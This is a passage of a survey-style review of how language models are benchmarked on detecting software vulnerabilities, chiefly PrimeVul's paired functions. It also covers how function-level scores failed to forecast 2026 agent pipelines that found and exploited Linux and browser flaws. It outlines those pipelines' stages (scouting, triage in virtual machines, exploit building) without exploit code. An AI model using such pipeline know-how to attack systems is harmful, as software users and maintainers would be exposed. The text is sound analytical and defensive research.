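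The same system can score very differently when rerun. GPTLens, an older pipeline in which one model proposes flaws and another criticises them, got 13.6% of pairs right in the test by Peng and colleagues and 0.5% in *CLEAR* (2026). The published figure with GPT-4o is 10.1%. *CLEAR* reports that its pipeline raised pair-correct by 130.7% over the previous best multi-agent method, but a relative gain means little when the baselines vary this much.

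*AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) looks for evidence in the rest of the project. The pipeline marks suspicious lines in a function and traces their variables through other files. DeepSeek-V3.1 then argues for and against a vulnerability, and a further call checks both arguments against the traced code. AEGIS got 122 pairs right and reversed 63, a net score of 13.6 points. Fang and colleagues chose to follow up two suspicious lines per function after trying one to ten on the same test pairs. AEGIS got 112 pairs right with three lines and 93 with ten, so the 122 is probably a little optimistic.

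Fang and colleagues reran only one trained detector, LLMxCPG, which got 28 pairs right. They quote a much better result for ReVD, which learns from preferred and rejected explanations. Its seven-billion-parameter model got 78 pairs right and reversed only ten, for a net score of 15.6 points. That is slightly higher than the net score of AEGIS, which uses a larger model, traced code and several calls.

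*VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) supplies security rules that a model has extracted from past fixes, such as a rule that a program must check whether the name on a server's certificate matches the server it meant to reach. GPT-5 judged the explanations as well as the verdicts, so the percentages should be compared with OpenVul's. The rules raised DeepSeek-R1's pair-correct score from 18.9% to 22.8%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 17.2% with the rules and 3.9% with a chain-of-thought prompt. Switching from DeepSeek-V3 to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 thus raised pair-correct about as much as adding the whole pipeline to DeepSeek-V3 did, although DeepSeek-R1 without the rules also reversed more pairs.

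Under this scoring, ReVD got 7.4% of pairs right and the fine-tuned VulTrial got 12.3%. ReVD's net score was −0.9 points, so its good results on plain verdicts don't carry over to its explanations. Zhu and colleagues report that the rules raised Claude Sonnet 4's pair-correct rate from 3.2% to 6.9%, with a net score of 7.3. A net score can't exceed the pair-correct rate, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

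### A pipeline that receives the fix

The highest published figure for PrimeVul's pairs is 64.4%. It comes from Phoenix, a three-stage pipeline that Wang and Huang (2026) describe in *Security Is Relative* and that uses small open models with 9 and 14 billion parameters.

1. The first model receives the vulnerable function, the fixed function, the CVE description and the developer's commit message. It compares the two versions and cuts each down to the lines that matter, which shortens the average function from 5,298 characters to 911.
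2. The second model receives the shortened pair and the same documents. It writes a security requirement that the fixed version meets and the vulnerable version violates.
3. The third model receives the requirement and one of the shortened versions, and decides whether the code complies.

The requirement is written in Gherkin, a format for software tests that uses the words "given", "when" and "then". For `set_name`, it might read, "Given a name of 64 bytes or more, when the program calls `set_name`, then the function returns an error before it copies anything." The third model only has to look for that length check.

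Wang and Huang deny that this is a leak. They point out that the third model never sees both versions, and that PrimeVul's pairs are the standard test for everyone. They add that in real use, the requirement could come from a project's existing tests, a security policy or a human auditor.

The comparison is still unfair because the second model wrote the requirement from the fix, so the requirement describes the difference between the two versions. VulTriage, VulAgent and the other systems have to judge a function without its fix or a description of its flaw, as would anyone looking for an unknown vulnerability. A policy or test written in advance would help in the same way only if it happened to cover the exact condition the developers had missed. The 64.4% therefore measures how well a small model can check code against a known requirement, not how well it detects unknown vulnerabilities.

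When Wang and Huang withheld the requirement, the third model got 85 of 427 pairs right (19.9%). Even this result benefits from the fix, because the model read only the lines that the first stage had selected by comparing the two versions.

The experiment is a useful test of checking because the model knew what to look for. It still failed on more than a third of the pairs. It cleared 60 vulnerable functions, and in 44 of them it confidently concluded that the code met the requirement. In one function from PHP, a loop continues as long as an unsigned number is at least zero, which is always true. The third model found this check but didn't notice that it had no effect.

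Wang and Huang also give a good argument for stating the requirement. One function from the mruby project appears twice in the paired data with identical text, labelled benign as the fix for one CVE and vulnerable because of another, so no detector that reads only the function can get both labels right.

### Newer models, training and extra steps compared

The table gives the main paired results on PrimeVul since 2024 as percentages of pairs. The two 2024 rows use the original 564 pairs, four rows use samples of 200, and the rest use all or nearly all of the current 435. The VulInstruct row uses its plain verdicts, which Fang and colleagues quote. Some call counts are minimums inferred from the pipeline's design.

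| System | Underlying model | Task training | Extra context | Model calls | Correct | Reversed | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, 2024 | GPT-4 | no | none | 1 | 12.9 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Chain of thought | GPT-4o | no | none | 1 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Short prompt, 200 pairs | DeepSeek-R1 | no | none | 3 | 17 | about 3 | 14 |
| Short prompt, 200 pairs | Claude Opus 4.8 | no | none | 3 | 9 | about 4 | 5 |
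| VulTrial | GPT-3.5 | no | none | 4 | 15.6 | 14.3 | 1.4 |
| VulTrial | GPT-4o | no | none | 4 | 18.6 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| VulInstruct | DeepSeek-V3 | no | rules from past fixes | 5 or more | 11.9 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| VulAgent | GPT-4o | no | project code | about 9 | 26.6 | 10.1 | 16.5 |
| VulAgent | Muse-Glimmer-30B | no | project code | about 9 | 13.3 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| VulAgent | Qwen3.8-27B | no | project code | about 9 | 20.2 | 11.3 | 8.9 |
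| VulAgent | GLM-5.3-Flash | no | project code | about 9 | 14.3 | 8.7 | 5.6 |
| VulTriage | GPT-4o | no | CWE entries | 3 | 33.8 | 6.7 | 27.1 |
| VulTriage | Muse-Glimmer-30B | no | CWE entries | 3 | 14.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| VulTriage | Qwen3.8-27B | no | CWE entries | 3 | 16.1 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| VulTriage | GLM-5.3-Flash | no | CWE entries | 3 | 26.0 | 7.6 | 18.4 |
| AEGIS | DeepSeek-V3.1 | no | traced project code | 5 or more | 28.0 | 14.5 | 13.6 |
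| ReasonVul | Phi-4, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 | no | coding rules, a past fix | 3 to 9 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 39.5 |
| Search tools, 200 pairs | Qwen3.8-27B | no | project code | many | – | – | 18.5 |
| Search tools, 200 pairs | Claude Opus 5.5 | no | project code | many | 42.0 | 2.5 | 39.5 |
| UniXcoder, 2024 | UniXcoder | yes | none | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| MoEVD | CodeBERT | yes | none | 1 | 9.0 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
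| LLMxCPG | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | yes | code slices | 2 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| ReVD | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | yes | none | 1 | 17.9 | 2.3 | 15.6 |
| VulTrial, tuned | GPT-4o | 50 pairs | none | 4 | 22.1 | 11.7 | 10.3 |
| REVA | Muse-Glimmer-30B | yes | threat model, project code | 1 | 20.2 | 2.5 | 17.7 |
| REVA | Qwen3.8-27B | yes | threat model, project code | 1 | 22.1 | 3.0 | 19.1 |
| REVA | GLM-5.3-Flash | yes | threat model, project code | 1 | 22.3 | 2.3 | 20.0 |
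| Phoenix | Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | no | the fix and the CVE text | 4 per pair | 64.4 | about 1 | about 63 |

The effect of extra steps is easiest to see with GPT-4o, where the rows differ only in the method used. Its net score rises from 2.5 points with one prompt to 7.1 with VulTrial, 16.5 with VulAgent and 27.1 with VulTriage. Lbath and Amini couldn't reproduce VulTriage's gain, the largest of the three. With the three 2026 models, asking for a yes-or-no answer gives a net score of about 0 to 5 points. VulTriage clearly improves on that with GLM but adds only a few points with the other two.

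Using a newer model has a less consistent effect. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o raised VulTrial's net score by almost six points. In VulTriage, three models released in the same autumn range from 7 to 18 points, so the choice of model can matter more than its release date.

Training gives more even results when the underlying model is large. The three REVA scores are within 2.3 points of each other. UniXcoder was also trained on PrimeVul's labels, but its net score is close to zero. Combining the labels with a large model raised the net score 15 to 17 points above the score for that model's direct answers.

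This probably doesn't require a model from 2026. ReVD builds on a seven-billion-parameter model from 2024, and its published score is within the margin of error of REVA's. The simplest test would be to train the REVA probe on an older model, which nobody has done.

Opus 5.5 with tools scores about 20 points above the best REVA result, so the most credible high score in the table comes from a system with no task-specific training. No published experiment combines a trained probe with long analysis. Lbath and Amini plan a first step, letting the model write a short analysis of the function before the probe reads the model's activations.

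## How labels, missing context and training shortcuts limit the scores

Even Claude Opus 5.5 with search tools got fewer than half of PrimeVul's pairs right. Part of the shortfall comes from the test, because some labels are wrong and a single function often omits information needed to judge whether it is vulnerable. The rest comes from the models, including trained detectors that learn to recognise features other than the flaw.

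### Labels in the older datasets

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, two security researchers spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 each from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Each read the commit and any CVE report, then decided independently whether the function was the source of a flaw. They agreed on 82% of the functions and settled the rest by discussion.

Only 151 of the 300 functions were vulnerable: 39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul. Another 146 were wrongly labelled vulnerable, and the researchers could not decide on the remaining three. Of the 146, 71 had changed only because a fix elsewhere required it, just as adding a parameter to `set_name` would require changing its callers. Another 41 came from commits that the dataset builders had mistaken for security fixes, and 34 contained unrelated edits such as new comments.

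An earlier audit by Croft and colleagues found errors in at least 20% of Devign's labels and 45.7% of BigVul's. The Devign figure is much lower than the new one partly because the audit also covered functions labelled benign, and those labels are more often correct. Croft and colleagues also counted a function as vulnerable if it merely called a vulnerable one.

PrimeVul's stricter rules avoid most of these errors, and its creators estimated the error rate at 8% to 14%. Its CWE codes may be less reliable. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) compared the CWE codes of 88 PrimeVul samples with their own labels for the same Linux kernel vulnerabilities and found 27 of the codes wrong. These errors are a further problem for tests that require the exact CWE code.

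### Functions that are vulnerable only in context

The two researchers then concluded that a reader could not recognise any of the 151 real vulnerabilities from the function alone. For example, one TensorFlow Lite function divides by its argument `num_splits` and crashes if the argument is zero. Whether it can be zero depends on the function's callers, which may all check the value first.

The missing information was the value of an argument in 40% to 47% of the cases, depending on the dataset, and the behaviour of another function in 43% to 52%. The problem also affects benign functions. The researchers tried to invent a program in which each of 90 functions labelled benign would be vulnerable, and they succeeded for 82.

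This standard is strict, and the broken `set_name` would fail it too, since every caller might already limit `len`. But a careful reviewer would still object to the broken version and accept the repaired one, which is all a paired test requires. A function's code can therefore give good reason to prefer one version even when it leaves uncertain whether a vulnerability exists.

Some PrimeVul pairs give a detector almost no grounds for calling one version vulnerable and the other safe. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in the MariaDB database whose entire body was `return true;`. The fix changed it to `return used_tables() == 0;`. The old version led the query optimiser to treat changing expressions as constants, which crashed the database, but nothing in that one line shows this.

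### What a perfect reader could score

Suppose that for a share u of the pairs, the function's code alone is not enough to tell which version is vulnerable, so a perfect reader gives both versions the same answer. It gets every other pair right, so its pair-correct rate is 1 − u. A wrong label has the same effect as missing context. If the function never contained the flaw, both versions are equally safe, and the perfect reader gives them the same answer.

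| Assumption | u | Highest pair-correct rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14% of labels wrong, the higher estimate for PrimeVul | 0.14 | 86% |
| 61% of labels wrong, as in the BigVul sample | 0.61 | 39% |
| 14% wrong, and half of the other pairs need outside code | 0.57 | 43% |
| 14% wrong, and 80% of the other pairs need outside code | 0.83 | 17% |

On PrimeVul, GPT-4 got 12.94% of pairs right in 2024, and the seven newer models got between 7% and 18%. Wrong labels alone cannot explain such low scores. If they were the only cause, 82% of the labels would have to be wrong for the best model to score 18%. That is about six times the higher estimate for PrimeVul. Even with labels as poor as BigVul's, a model could score twice as high.

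Missing context could lower the ceiling to about 17%, but only if about four fifths of the correctly labelled pairs were undecidable. Nobody has measured this share for PrimeVul. It could be nearly all of them by the strict standard, but far fewer by a reviewer's standard. Even a ceiling near 17% would not explain why Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 9%. Ceka and colleagues also raised scores considerably by improving the instructions, without adding code, so the earlier scores were below the ceiling.

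A reader that tosses a coin for each undecidable function raises its pair-correct rate to 1 − 0.75u, but its net score stays at 1 − u on average. The net score is therefore safer to compare with the ceiling. On PrimeVul, the best of the seven models had a net score of 14 points, which is even further below the ceilings in the first three rows.

A model can score above the ceiling by making informed guesses, because fixes usually add checks and the probes described earlier found a usable signal in the function's text. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that 8.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's patches closely matched the developers' own, so public fixes may also be in the training data. This would tend to raise scores rather than limit them.

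### Adding the missing code

If missing context is the main limit, supplying it should raise the scores considerably. In *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 13 models on 400 pairs. They added called functions, macros, type definitions and global variables. In their full dataset, this context averages about 13,000 tokens per pair, compared with 1,600 for the function itself.

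One of their examples shows how such code can prevent a false alarm. A repaired function calls `erealloc`, which enlarges a block of memory. Given only the repaired function, GPT-4o flagged a possible null pointer from `erealloc`. But `erealloc` is written to end the program instead of returning a null pointer.

Without context, most models had an accuracy between 50% and 55%. When the models had context and GPT-4o judged their explanations much as in OpenVul, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% accuracy and got 37% of pairs right. Smaller models reached about 60% accuracy.

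Context may not explain all of this rise, because the scoring also changed. The prompt also described a type of flaw and used comments to mark the statements and parameters connected with the known vulnerability. Someone looking for an unknown flaw would not have those comments.

Even with this help, DeepSeek-R1 missed about half of the vulnerabilities. Wrong labels can't explain many of these misses, because Li, Xu and colleagues checked 50 pairs by hand and found 98% of the labels correct. They also examined 21 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged repaired code as vulnerable and DeepSeek-V3 did not. DeepSeek-R1 overlooked the fix in only two of them. In the other 19, it identified the fix but wrongly judged it insufficient, so the errors came from faulty reasoning about code it had been given. In six of those 19, it first reached the right conclusion and then reversed it.

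### Context for trained detectors

Small trained detectors did worse when given context. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained CodeBERT and UniXcoder on three datasets, with and without the raw text of callers, called functions and global variables. Adding this text lowered accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. On PrimeVul functions, UniXcoder's accuracy dropped from 56.7% to 54.2%. The input limit of 1,024 tokens left little room for context, but shorter summaries of the context didn't help these models either.

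CPRVul combines context with written reasoning. GPT-4.1 summarises each piece of surrounding code, noting for example whether a caller passes on unchecked user input, and ranks the pieces by relevance. A Qwen2.5-Coder model then learns from analyses that GPT-4.1 wrote with access to the fix and the CVE description. On PrimeVul functions, the 32-billion-parameter version was 67.8% accurate and the 7-billion-parameter version 62.7%.

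Most of the gain came from the written analyses. When the researchers removed them but kept the selected context, the larger model's accuracy fell to 52.5%. When they removed the context selection instead, accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, to 65.4%. That loss is within the margin of error, although losses on the other two datasets were similar. GPT-4.1 was given the answers before it wrote the analyses. In OpenVul, the same practice taught models to invent reasons. CPRVul's score counts only verdicts, so it would not show whether its models also invent reasons.

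CPRVul's 67.8% is also not comparable with most PrimeVul scores. The reported percentages fit a test of 1,102 functions, a fifth of the 5,508 left after the researchers removed long ones. PrimeVul's own split reserves only about a tenth for testing, so the researchers seem to have split the data again. The scores they quote for other systems, such as VulTrial's 55.2%, come from the standard test. A new split can change scores considerably, as it did when Lbath and Amini's probe was tested on newer code and its accuracy fell.

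The results by flaw type suggest that code outside the function matters more for permission and access-control flaws than for out-of-bounds writes. CPRVul scored 79% and UniXcoder 52% on permission and access-control flaws, compared with 62% and 59% on out-of-bounds writes. This may be because permission checks are often in a calling function, while a missing bounds check may be visible next to the write. But the permissions group had only 48 functions, and the two systems differ in much besides the context they use.

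### Whether stronger models gain more

A model that looks up code as needed may get more from context than one given a fixed selection. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on JitVul, which contains 879 pairs of function versions derived from PrimeVul. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were given the function alone, the function with up to five similar callers and called functions, or tools for finding callers, called functions and definitions. The models with tools were better at telling the two versions in a pair apart, but they still analysed them inconsistently, sometimes reading too much into a safety check.

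Stronger models probably gain more from context, but none of these experiments isolates the effect. CodeBERT and UniXcoder lost accuracy when they received more code. In the tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, an eight-billion-parameter model did about as well as DeepSeek-R1 without context, and larger models did better than it once the tests added context and judged the models' explanations. However, OpenVul's results suggest that judging explanations is enough to separate large models from small ones.

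Opus 5.5's large lead over other models with the same search tools also suggests that surrounding code helps, but the lead could come from either better use of that code or better judgement of any code. A fair test would run old and new models on the same pairs, with and without the same context, and score all the answers the same way.

If stronger models do gain more from context, tests on isolated functions understate progress and partly explain why scores have stayed flat. The models' own errors explain the rest, since DeepSeek-R1 made many mistakes about fixes it had seen.

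### Detectors that learn the wrong thing

High scores can also overstate a detector's ability. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* tested a simple classifier that received only how often each word occurs in a function, not the order of the words. Its F1 was 86% on BigVul, where the best published detector had 96%, and 62% on Devign, where the best had 68%. On DiverseVul its F1 was only 11%, compared with 48% for the best detector. BigVul and Devign evidently contain clues to the label that have little to do with how the code works.

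Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger trained detectors also rely on such clues in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* They built two datasets with the same 24,747 vulnerable functions, then added 19,418 repaired versions to one and the same number of unrelated benign functions to the other. On each dataset, they trained five models with about seven or eight billion parameters, once to give only a verdict and once to write out reasoning first. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

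| Training | Benign functions in training | Benign functions in test | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | unrelated | unrelated | 84.4 | 22.8 | 61.6 |
| Verdict only | unrelated | repaired | 97.5 | 94.4 | 3.1 |
| Verdict only | repaired | repaired | 72.4 | 62.5 | 9.9 |
| With reasoning | unrelated | unrelated | 61.2 | 26.7 | 34.5 |
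| With reasoning | unrelated | repaired | 63.4 | 59.7 | 3.7 |
| With reasoning | repaired | repaired | 49.3 | 43.0 | 6.4 |

The detector that scores best on unrelated functions flags 94% of repaired functions as vulnerable, and the other four verdict-only models have false positive rates of 94% to 95%. Huang and colleagues call this the "Semantic Trap", in which models learn what kind of function tends to be vulnerable but not what makes it vulnerable.

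Memorisation may partly explain the 94%, though. Qwen3-8B's recall rose from 84% to 97% between the first two rows, although only the benign functions were supposed to change. The other four models show similar jumps. If the researchers split the two datasets separately, about 90% of the vulnerable functions in the repaired-version test would have been in the other dataset's training set. A detector that had memorised them would also flag their nearly identical repairs.

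The results for models trained on repaired versions are more reliable because the data split kept all functions from one commit together. These models' recall exceeded their false positive rate by only 5 to 11 points when they gave only a verdict, and by 3 to 7 points with reasoning. Reasoning therefore reduced false alarms mainly by making the models flag fewer functions.

The verdict-only models also did better when the fix was larger. In a separate experiment with complete pairs, their recall exceeded their false positive rate by 2 to 9 points when the two versions were almost identical, and by 17 to 28 points in the group with the largest edits. Huang and colleagues point out that small changes are harder for any reader to judge. A larger edit also makes it easier for a detector to identify a fix by its style alone.

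Training directly on the contrast between a flaw and its fix may help. *PatchCon* (2026) describes a detector trained this way that scored one vulnerable function 0.74 and its repaired version 0.26, although the fix only added the condition `|| set->dead`. In another pair, involving memory allocation, it scored the two versions almost the same, at 0.9981 and 0.9988. These are chosen examples, so they show that a detector can respond to a very small fix but not how often it does.

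### One answer for both versions

Zibaeirad and Vieira found an even more extreme pattern in 417 pairs from the Linux kernel. They reviewed the samples by hand and included macros, type definitions and, where a fix affected several functions, all of those functions. The best accuracy among eight untuned models and 15 fine-tuned ones was 52.1%.

Many of the models gave nearly every function the same answer. On the vulnerabilities from before 2025, GPT-4.1-mini flagged 6% of the vulnerable versions and cleared 94% of the repaired ones. A seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 flagged 96% of the vulnerable versions and cleared only 4.5% of the repaired ones. Both models were about as accurate as random guessing.

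Fine-tuning mostly changed which answer a model tended to give. After training on PrimeVul, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 1% of the vulnerable versions and cleared 98% of the repaired ones. After training on another dataset, VDISC, it flagged 90% of the vulnerable versions and cleared 7% of the repaired ones. The imbalance in PrimeVul's labels does not easily explain the first result, because the researchers had repeated the vulnerable examples until these made up nearly half of the training data.

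Missing context and wrong labels are unlikely to be the main reason for these results, since the researchers had addressed both. However, the models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, except possibly GPT-4.1-mini, whose size is not public. Fine-tuning also adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The experiment shows that context is not enough for models of this size, but it did not include the much stronger models that appeared later in 2026.

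## What the trend says about forecasting automated vulnerability discovery

Software companies, maintainers and governments would like to know how good AI systems will become at finding unknown flaws in real programs. Function-level scores are an obvious indicator to try because they are cheap to produce, public, and available for several generations of models. A backtest can show how well they would have worked by comparing what someone would have predicted from the data available in 2024 with what happened.

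### A forecast from the data of 2024

In the experiments by Ding and colleagues, GPT-3.5 with chain of thought got 6.2% of PrimeVul's pairs right and GPT-4 got 12.9%. With a plain prompt, the seven newer models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested in 2026 got between 7% and 18% right. A forecaster who expected the score to double with each generation would have predicted about 26% after one more generation and about 50% after two. Scores near 40% appeared only when researchers rewrote the instructions at length or gave the model search tools, and GPT-4 had neither.

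The 2024 data could not support a precise forecast. GPT-3.5 got 35 pairs right and GPT-4 got 73, so the true ratio between them could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.1. Applying that ratio twice more gives a pair-correct rate between 26% and 122%, and a rate above 100% is impossible. The choice of prompt matters even more. With the two-shot prompt, pair-correct fell from 5.7% for GPT-3.5 to 5.1% for GPT-4, and the same method would have predicted about 4% two generations later.

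A forecast based on the level of performance instead of the trend also failed, and its error had larger consequences. GPT-4 got fewer pairs right than random guessing would, and it gave both versions of a function the same answer in almost four fifths of the pairs. A forecaster might naturally have concluded from these results that language models could not find flaws in real code and would contribute little to the search for some years.

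### What happened in real software

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) is an early counterexample. It describes how Heelan found an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel's network file-sharing code using only OpenAI's o3 API. He used no tools or agent software, so the model only read code and wrote an analysis.

Agents that can also run programs found more flaws in 2026. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports on a talk by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who used the coding agent Claude Code to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel. Carlini said he had never found one of that kind before.

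The numbers then grew quickly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) counted over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities from six months of scanning, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Later in October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described an unreleased research model that had found critical flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems. The model combined flaws into five attacks that need little or no action from the victim.

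*A thousand fewer paths to root*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the largest single run, in which an automated pipeline validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them at a cost of $1.2 million. Each flaw lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw.

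*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes the pipeline's stages. Scout agents picked out the parts of the kernel most worth checking, and analyst agents read those parts and flagged suspicious logic. A triage stage then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine and succeeded for 1,724. Other agents built working exploits for 948 of these (55%) and drafted the patches. According to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), human researchers reviewed the findings before sending them to the kernel's maintainers.

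The run used GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities. In the same pipeline, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol produced exploits for 166 flaws, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), so the newer model exploited almost six times as many. Some of that gain may come from security training, since GPT-6 Cyber is a specialised version of GPT-6 Astra, while GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model. Both figures count exploits, so they don't show how many more flaws the newer model found.

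### Results by model generation

CyberGym, an academic benchmark, has the longest series of results. The Decoder describes it as a test of whether an agent can reproduce known software flaws. Anthropic reports that language models reproduced under 20% of its vulnerabilities in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Over roughly the same period, from DeepSeek-R1 to Claude Opus 4.8, the pair-correct score on PrimeVul fell in Cichoń and Dmitruk's plain-prompt test.

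*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, which were released only about two months apart. The researchers ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5. In a second test, the models tried to turn flaws already found in Firefox into working exploits.

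FrontierCyber, from the testing company Irregular, uses current software and hardware without planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two successive OpenAI models on it.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul pairs right, plain prompt | DeepSeek-R1: 17% | Claude Opus 4.8: 9% |
| CyberGym | early 2025: under 20% | 2026: over 85% |
| Crashes of the two mildest grades | Claude Opus 4.6: up to about 275 | Claude Mythos Preview: 595 |
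| Crashes of the worst grade (full control) | Claude Opus 4.6: 0 | Claude Mythos Preview: 10 |
| Working Firefox exploits | Claude Opus 4.6: 2 | Claude Mythos Preview: 181 |
| FrontierCyber, easy | GPT-5.6 Sol: 14% | GPT-6 Astra: 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | GPT-5.6 Sol: 15% | GPT-6 Astra: 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | GPT-5.6 Sol: 17% | GPT-6 Astra: 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
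| Linux flaws exploited | GPT-5.6 Sol: 166 | GPT-6 Cyber: 948 |

Results rise steeply on every test in which a model works on a running program, except the elite challenges, and the rise is steepest for exploitation. Mythos Preview roughly doubled the number of mild crashes, the closest measure of new discoveries in the table, while the number of Firefox exploits went from 2 to 181. Anyone forecasting discovery alone should expect smaller jumps than those in the headlines about exploits.

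CyberGym has become less useful because recent models all score near the top. The Decoder lists GPT-5.4 at 79.0%, GPT-5.5 at 81.8%, Mythos 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.5-Cyber at 85.6%. Anyone who watched only these scores in mid-2026 would have seen progress slow a few months before the OpenAI run.

### Sixty attempts at the same flaw

The divergence arises partly because a model searching for flaws can make many attempts. If a model finds a particular flaw in 5% of its runs, it has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding it at least once in 60 independent runs. In a test with one attempt per function, the same model would fail 19 times out of 20.

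A majority vote, which Cichoń and Dmitruk used, removes random errors but also removes the rare correct findings that a large search depends on. If a model spots a flaw in 5% of its answers, at least two of three answers will mention it less than 1% of the time.

A single-attempt test can also miss progress that matters when a model is run many times. If a newer model raises the chance of finding a flaw in one run from 0.1% to 1%, its single-attempt score rises by less than one percentage point, but its chance of finding the flaw at least once in 100 runs rises from about 10% to 63%.

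Real searches also rely on repeated attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. One run found a flaw that had been in the code for 27 years, and others produced several dozen more findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which one it would be. At an average of less than $20 per run, 60 attempts would cost under $1,200.

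The 95% figure assumes that the model can find the flaw. If half of all flaws have a 10% chance of being found in each run and the other half have none, the average is still 5%, but 60 runs find only about half of the flaws. Attempts by the same model tend to fail on the same cases. In OpenVul, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 42% with eight tries, but it would have scored 87% if each try had succeeded independently at its one-try rate.

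### A check that removes false alarms

Repeated attempts would help little if each one added more false alarms. In a large program, perhaps one function in 1,000 is vulnerable. Suppose a model flags 80% of the vulnerable functions and 40% of the benign ones, which is not unusual for the general models in the earlier sections. Suppose a second step tests every report and lets through 90% of the true ones and 0.01% of the false ones.

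| In a million functions | Flagged by the model | Left after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable (1,000) | 800 | 720 |
| Benign (999,000) | 399,600 | 40 |
| Share of reports that are right | 0.2% | 95% |

Without the check, a maintainer would have to read about 500 reports to find one real flaw. Halving the model's false positive rate to 20% would raise the share of correct reports only to 0.4%. The quality of the check matters far more. If it let through 1% of the false reports instead of 0.01%, only 15% of the remaining reports would be correct.

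AddressSanitizer provides a check this strict for memory errors. The tool stops a program and prints a report when the program touches memory it shouldn't. An agent that suspects a bug in `set_name` can call it with a 5,000-byte name. The broken version triggers a report, while the repaired version just returns an error. Running the code therefore distinguishes two versions that models often confuse when they only read them.

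Carlini and colleagues sent 112 reports from Claude Opus 4.6 to Firefox's developers, who confirmed every one, so the true share of false reports is probably below 3%. The later Opus 4.8, given only the text of a function, flagged both the vulnerable and the fixed version in 53% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pooled pairs. The two results are compatible because the model's first answer did not have to be right in the Firefox work.

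Testing 400,000 reports would still be expensive, so agents try to avoid unpromising code. Carlini and colleagues first have Claude rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting flaws, then start the search with the highest-rated files. Each run begins at a different file, which reduces duplicates. At the end, another copy of the model filters out reports that are technically correct but unimportant.

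Agents can also look up the callers and definitions that a single function leaves out. Function-level tests with a plain prompt allow none of this, so they measure only what a model can detect on a first reading. Much of the progress since 2024 has been in what models can do after that reading.

### Published forecasts and official assessments

Few organisations have published a forecast of AI vulnerability discovery that is specific enough to check. Anthropic did so when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, estimating that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). Axios was already describing GPT-5.5's similar abilities on 5 May, so the lead lasted four weeks at most. On 13 May, Schneier's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported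 that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the two models comparable.

That forecast was about the gap between companies, which depends partly on what rivals have built but not yet released. Public test scores contain little information about unreleased work. Most other official judgements are assessments of one finished model, and readers can easily mistake them for forecasts.

In March 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Its success rate at developing exploits without help was close to zero. This was accurate, but Mythos Preview appeared a month later. The near-zero score was a poor guide to the next model's ability, just as GPT-4's low score on PrimeVul had been.

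OpenAI's assessments follow a similar course. Critical is the highest risk level in its Preparedness Framework. In mid-2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below Critical because it found that the model could discover vulnerabilities and build parts of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical.

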